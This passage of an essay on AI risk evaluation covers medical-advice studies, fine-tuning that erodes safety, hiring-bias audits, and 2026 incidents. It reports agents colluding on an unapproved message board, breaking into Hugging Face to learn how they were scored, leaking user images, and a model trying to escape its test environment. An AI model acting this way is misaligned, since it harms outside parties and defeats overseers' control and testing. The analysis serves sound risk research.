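Testing one model can replace testing 1,000 products only if the products behave much as the model did in the test. The Oxford-led study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found a case where this condition fails badly. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Each participant was randomly assigned to use one of three language models or any other source they liked.

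| | Model alone | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Fewer than 34.5% |
| Chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance | 56.3% | Fewer than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than people who didn't. Much of the problem was that users left out symptoms and didn't always recognise a correct suggestion. Neither standard medical exam questions nor tests in which another program played the patient predicted these results. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but an examiner would have to test them with real people to find out.

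A company that builds on a model may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even ordinary, harmless examples can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. These are laboratory results, and nobody knows how often companies' fine-tuning has such effects. But they show that the results of a safety test on the original model may not hold for a fine-tuned copy.

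The pymetrics records show a similar problem in a narrow system. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. That ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule, so an auditor who looked only at the vendor's overall figures would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers checked each position separately, about 11% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

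Tests of a model seem better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a model misses a dangerous interaction between two drugs, most products that rely on its medical knowledge will miss it too, unless their developers add a separate check. A model that passes the test can still fail when a worried patient describes only half the symptoms, or after a supplier retrains it. Testing the model can save much repeated work on gaps in knowledge, but someone still has to test the product for other faults.

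A researcher could measure how much work testing a shared model saves. They could check 50 products built on one model for each of the model's known faults and count how often the faults appear. If nearly all of them appear in nearly every product, tests of the model deserve much of the attention they get. The researcher would also need to check the products for faults that the model did not have.

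### The security events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

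More incidents came to light that autumn. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases, some in tests and others in the real world, in which frontier models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Most of the cases are not known to have harmed anyone, though, and many were failed attempts.

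On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April.

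The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what these models can do under favourable conditions, not how likely an attack on a real company is. Still, the models' abilities are growing fast enough to justify testing frontier models often. A sepsis score that hospitals installed in 2022 may predict sepsis badly, but it will not have learned to attack computer networks since then.

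The Hugging Face break-in provides some of the evidence that the institute's tests lack, because it happened on a real company's systems and no person ordered it. Mills reports that some at OpenAI regard it as a one-off, because the company was testing an unreleased model in an unusual way and has since improved its controls. But other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can foresee every way round their safeguards.

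### How a rare disaster can dominate expected risk

Expected loss depends on severity as well as probability, so one unlikely disaster can outweigh many common harms. Suppose that 10,000 narrow systems each cause $100,000 of damage a year, or $1 billion in total, and that one frontier model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The model's expected loss is $10 billion a year, ten times that of all the narrow systems together.

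In this invented example, a decade has a 90% chance of passing without the disaster. In that case, even a complete incident database would contain only harms from narrow systems. A low count of past harm from frontier models is therefore weak evidence against the severity argument. The same reasoning underlies Neyman's rule that researchers should study a group more closely when its outcomes vary widely.

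However, the argument depends heavily on the 1% figure. At 0.1%, the two expected losses would be equal, and at 0.01%, the narrow systems' expected loss would be ten times that of the general models. The record so far is too short to show which figure is right. Even if the yearly probability of a disaster were 52%, there would be a 5% chance of four years without one, which is roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1% by the same standard would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the models are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

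Engineers who study rare accidents deal with this by estimating the probability of each step that leads to one. For an AI disaster, the steps might be that a model is capable of causing it, the model or someone using it tries to, the safeguards fail, and nobody contains the damage. The UK tests provide evidence about capability, and the Hugging Face break-in provides some evidence about attempts and safeguards. This is much better than guessing the final probability directly. But if an analyst knows each of the four probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the highest and lowest estimates of the final probability can differ by a factor of 10,000, a range that could easily include both 1% and 0.01%.

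Narrow systems can also cause large-scale harm, as Michigan's fraud program and Knight Capital's trading software did. At the pymetrics positions that disadvantaged Black or Asian applicants, equal treatment would have produced about 41,000 more recommendations for those two groups. Such harm is usually limited to the people a system scores or the money it controls, which makes the worst case easier to estimate. The worst case can still be large, because narrow software can also control weapons or a power grid. The severity argument therefore supports extra attention to any system with a very large worst case, including some that are not frontier models.

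Critics can also reply that frontier models produce so many records of trouble because companies watch them so closely. According to Mills, Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where it could not complete the task otherwise. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, about ten times the number of incidents in the whole AI Incident Database. No lender tries to provoke wrongful refusals from its credit model on that scale.

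Press coverage adds to the imbalance. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents from 18 publishers about the Hugging Face break-in, while about 80% of the relationships in their data appeared in only one document in a given month. Heavy monitoring and coverage explain why there are so many records, so the tens of thousands of cases shouldn't be compared with the few known failures of benefit systems. But the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company, by about 700 agents is alarming however many other tests OpenAI ran.

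Even if the severity argument is right, it justifies only some of the attention that general-purpose models receive. It supports studying whether models could cause a disaster and how to prevent one, but it gives little reason to study chatbots' everyday factual errors rather than a welfare office's errors. Silva and Oduro found that few academic safety papers focus on catastrophic risk. Much of the other research, on how models work internally or how to train them to behave, could help prevent a disaster indirectly. But researchers who cite catastrophic risk to defend the current concentration on general-purpose models would need to show that this research does so.
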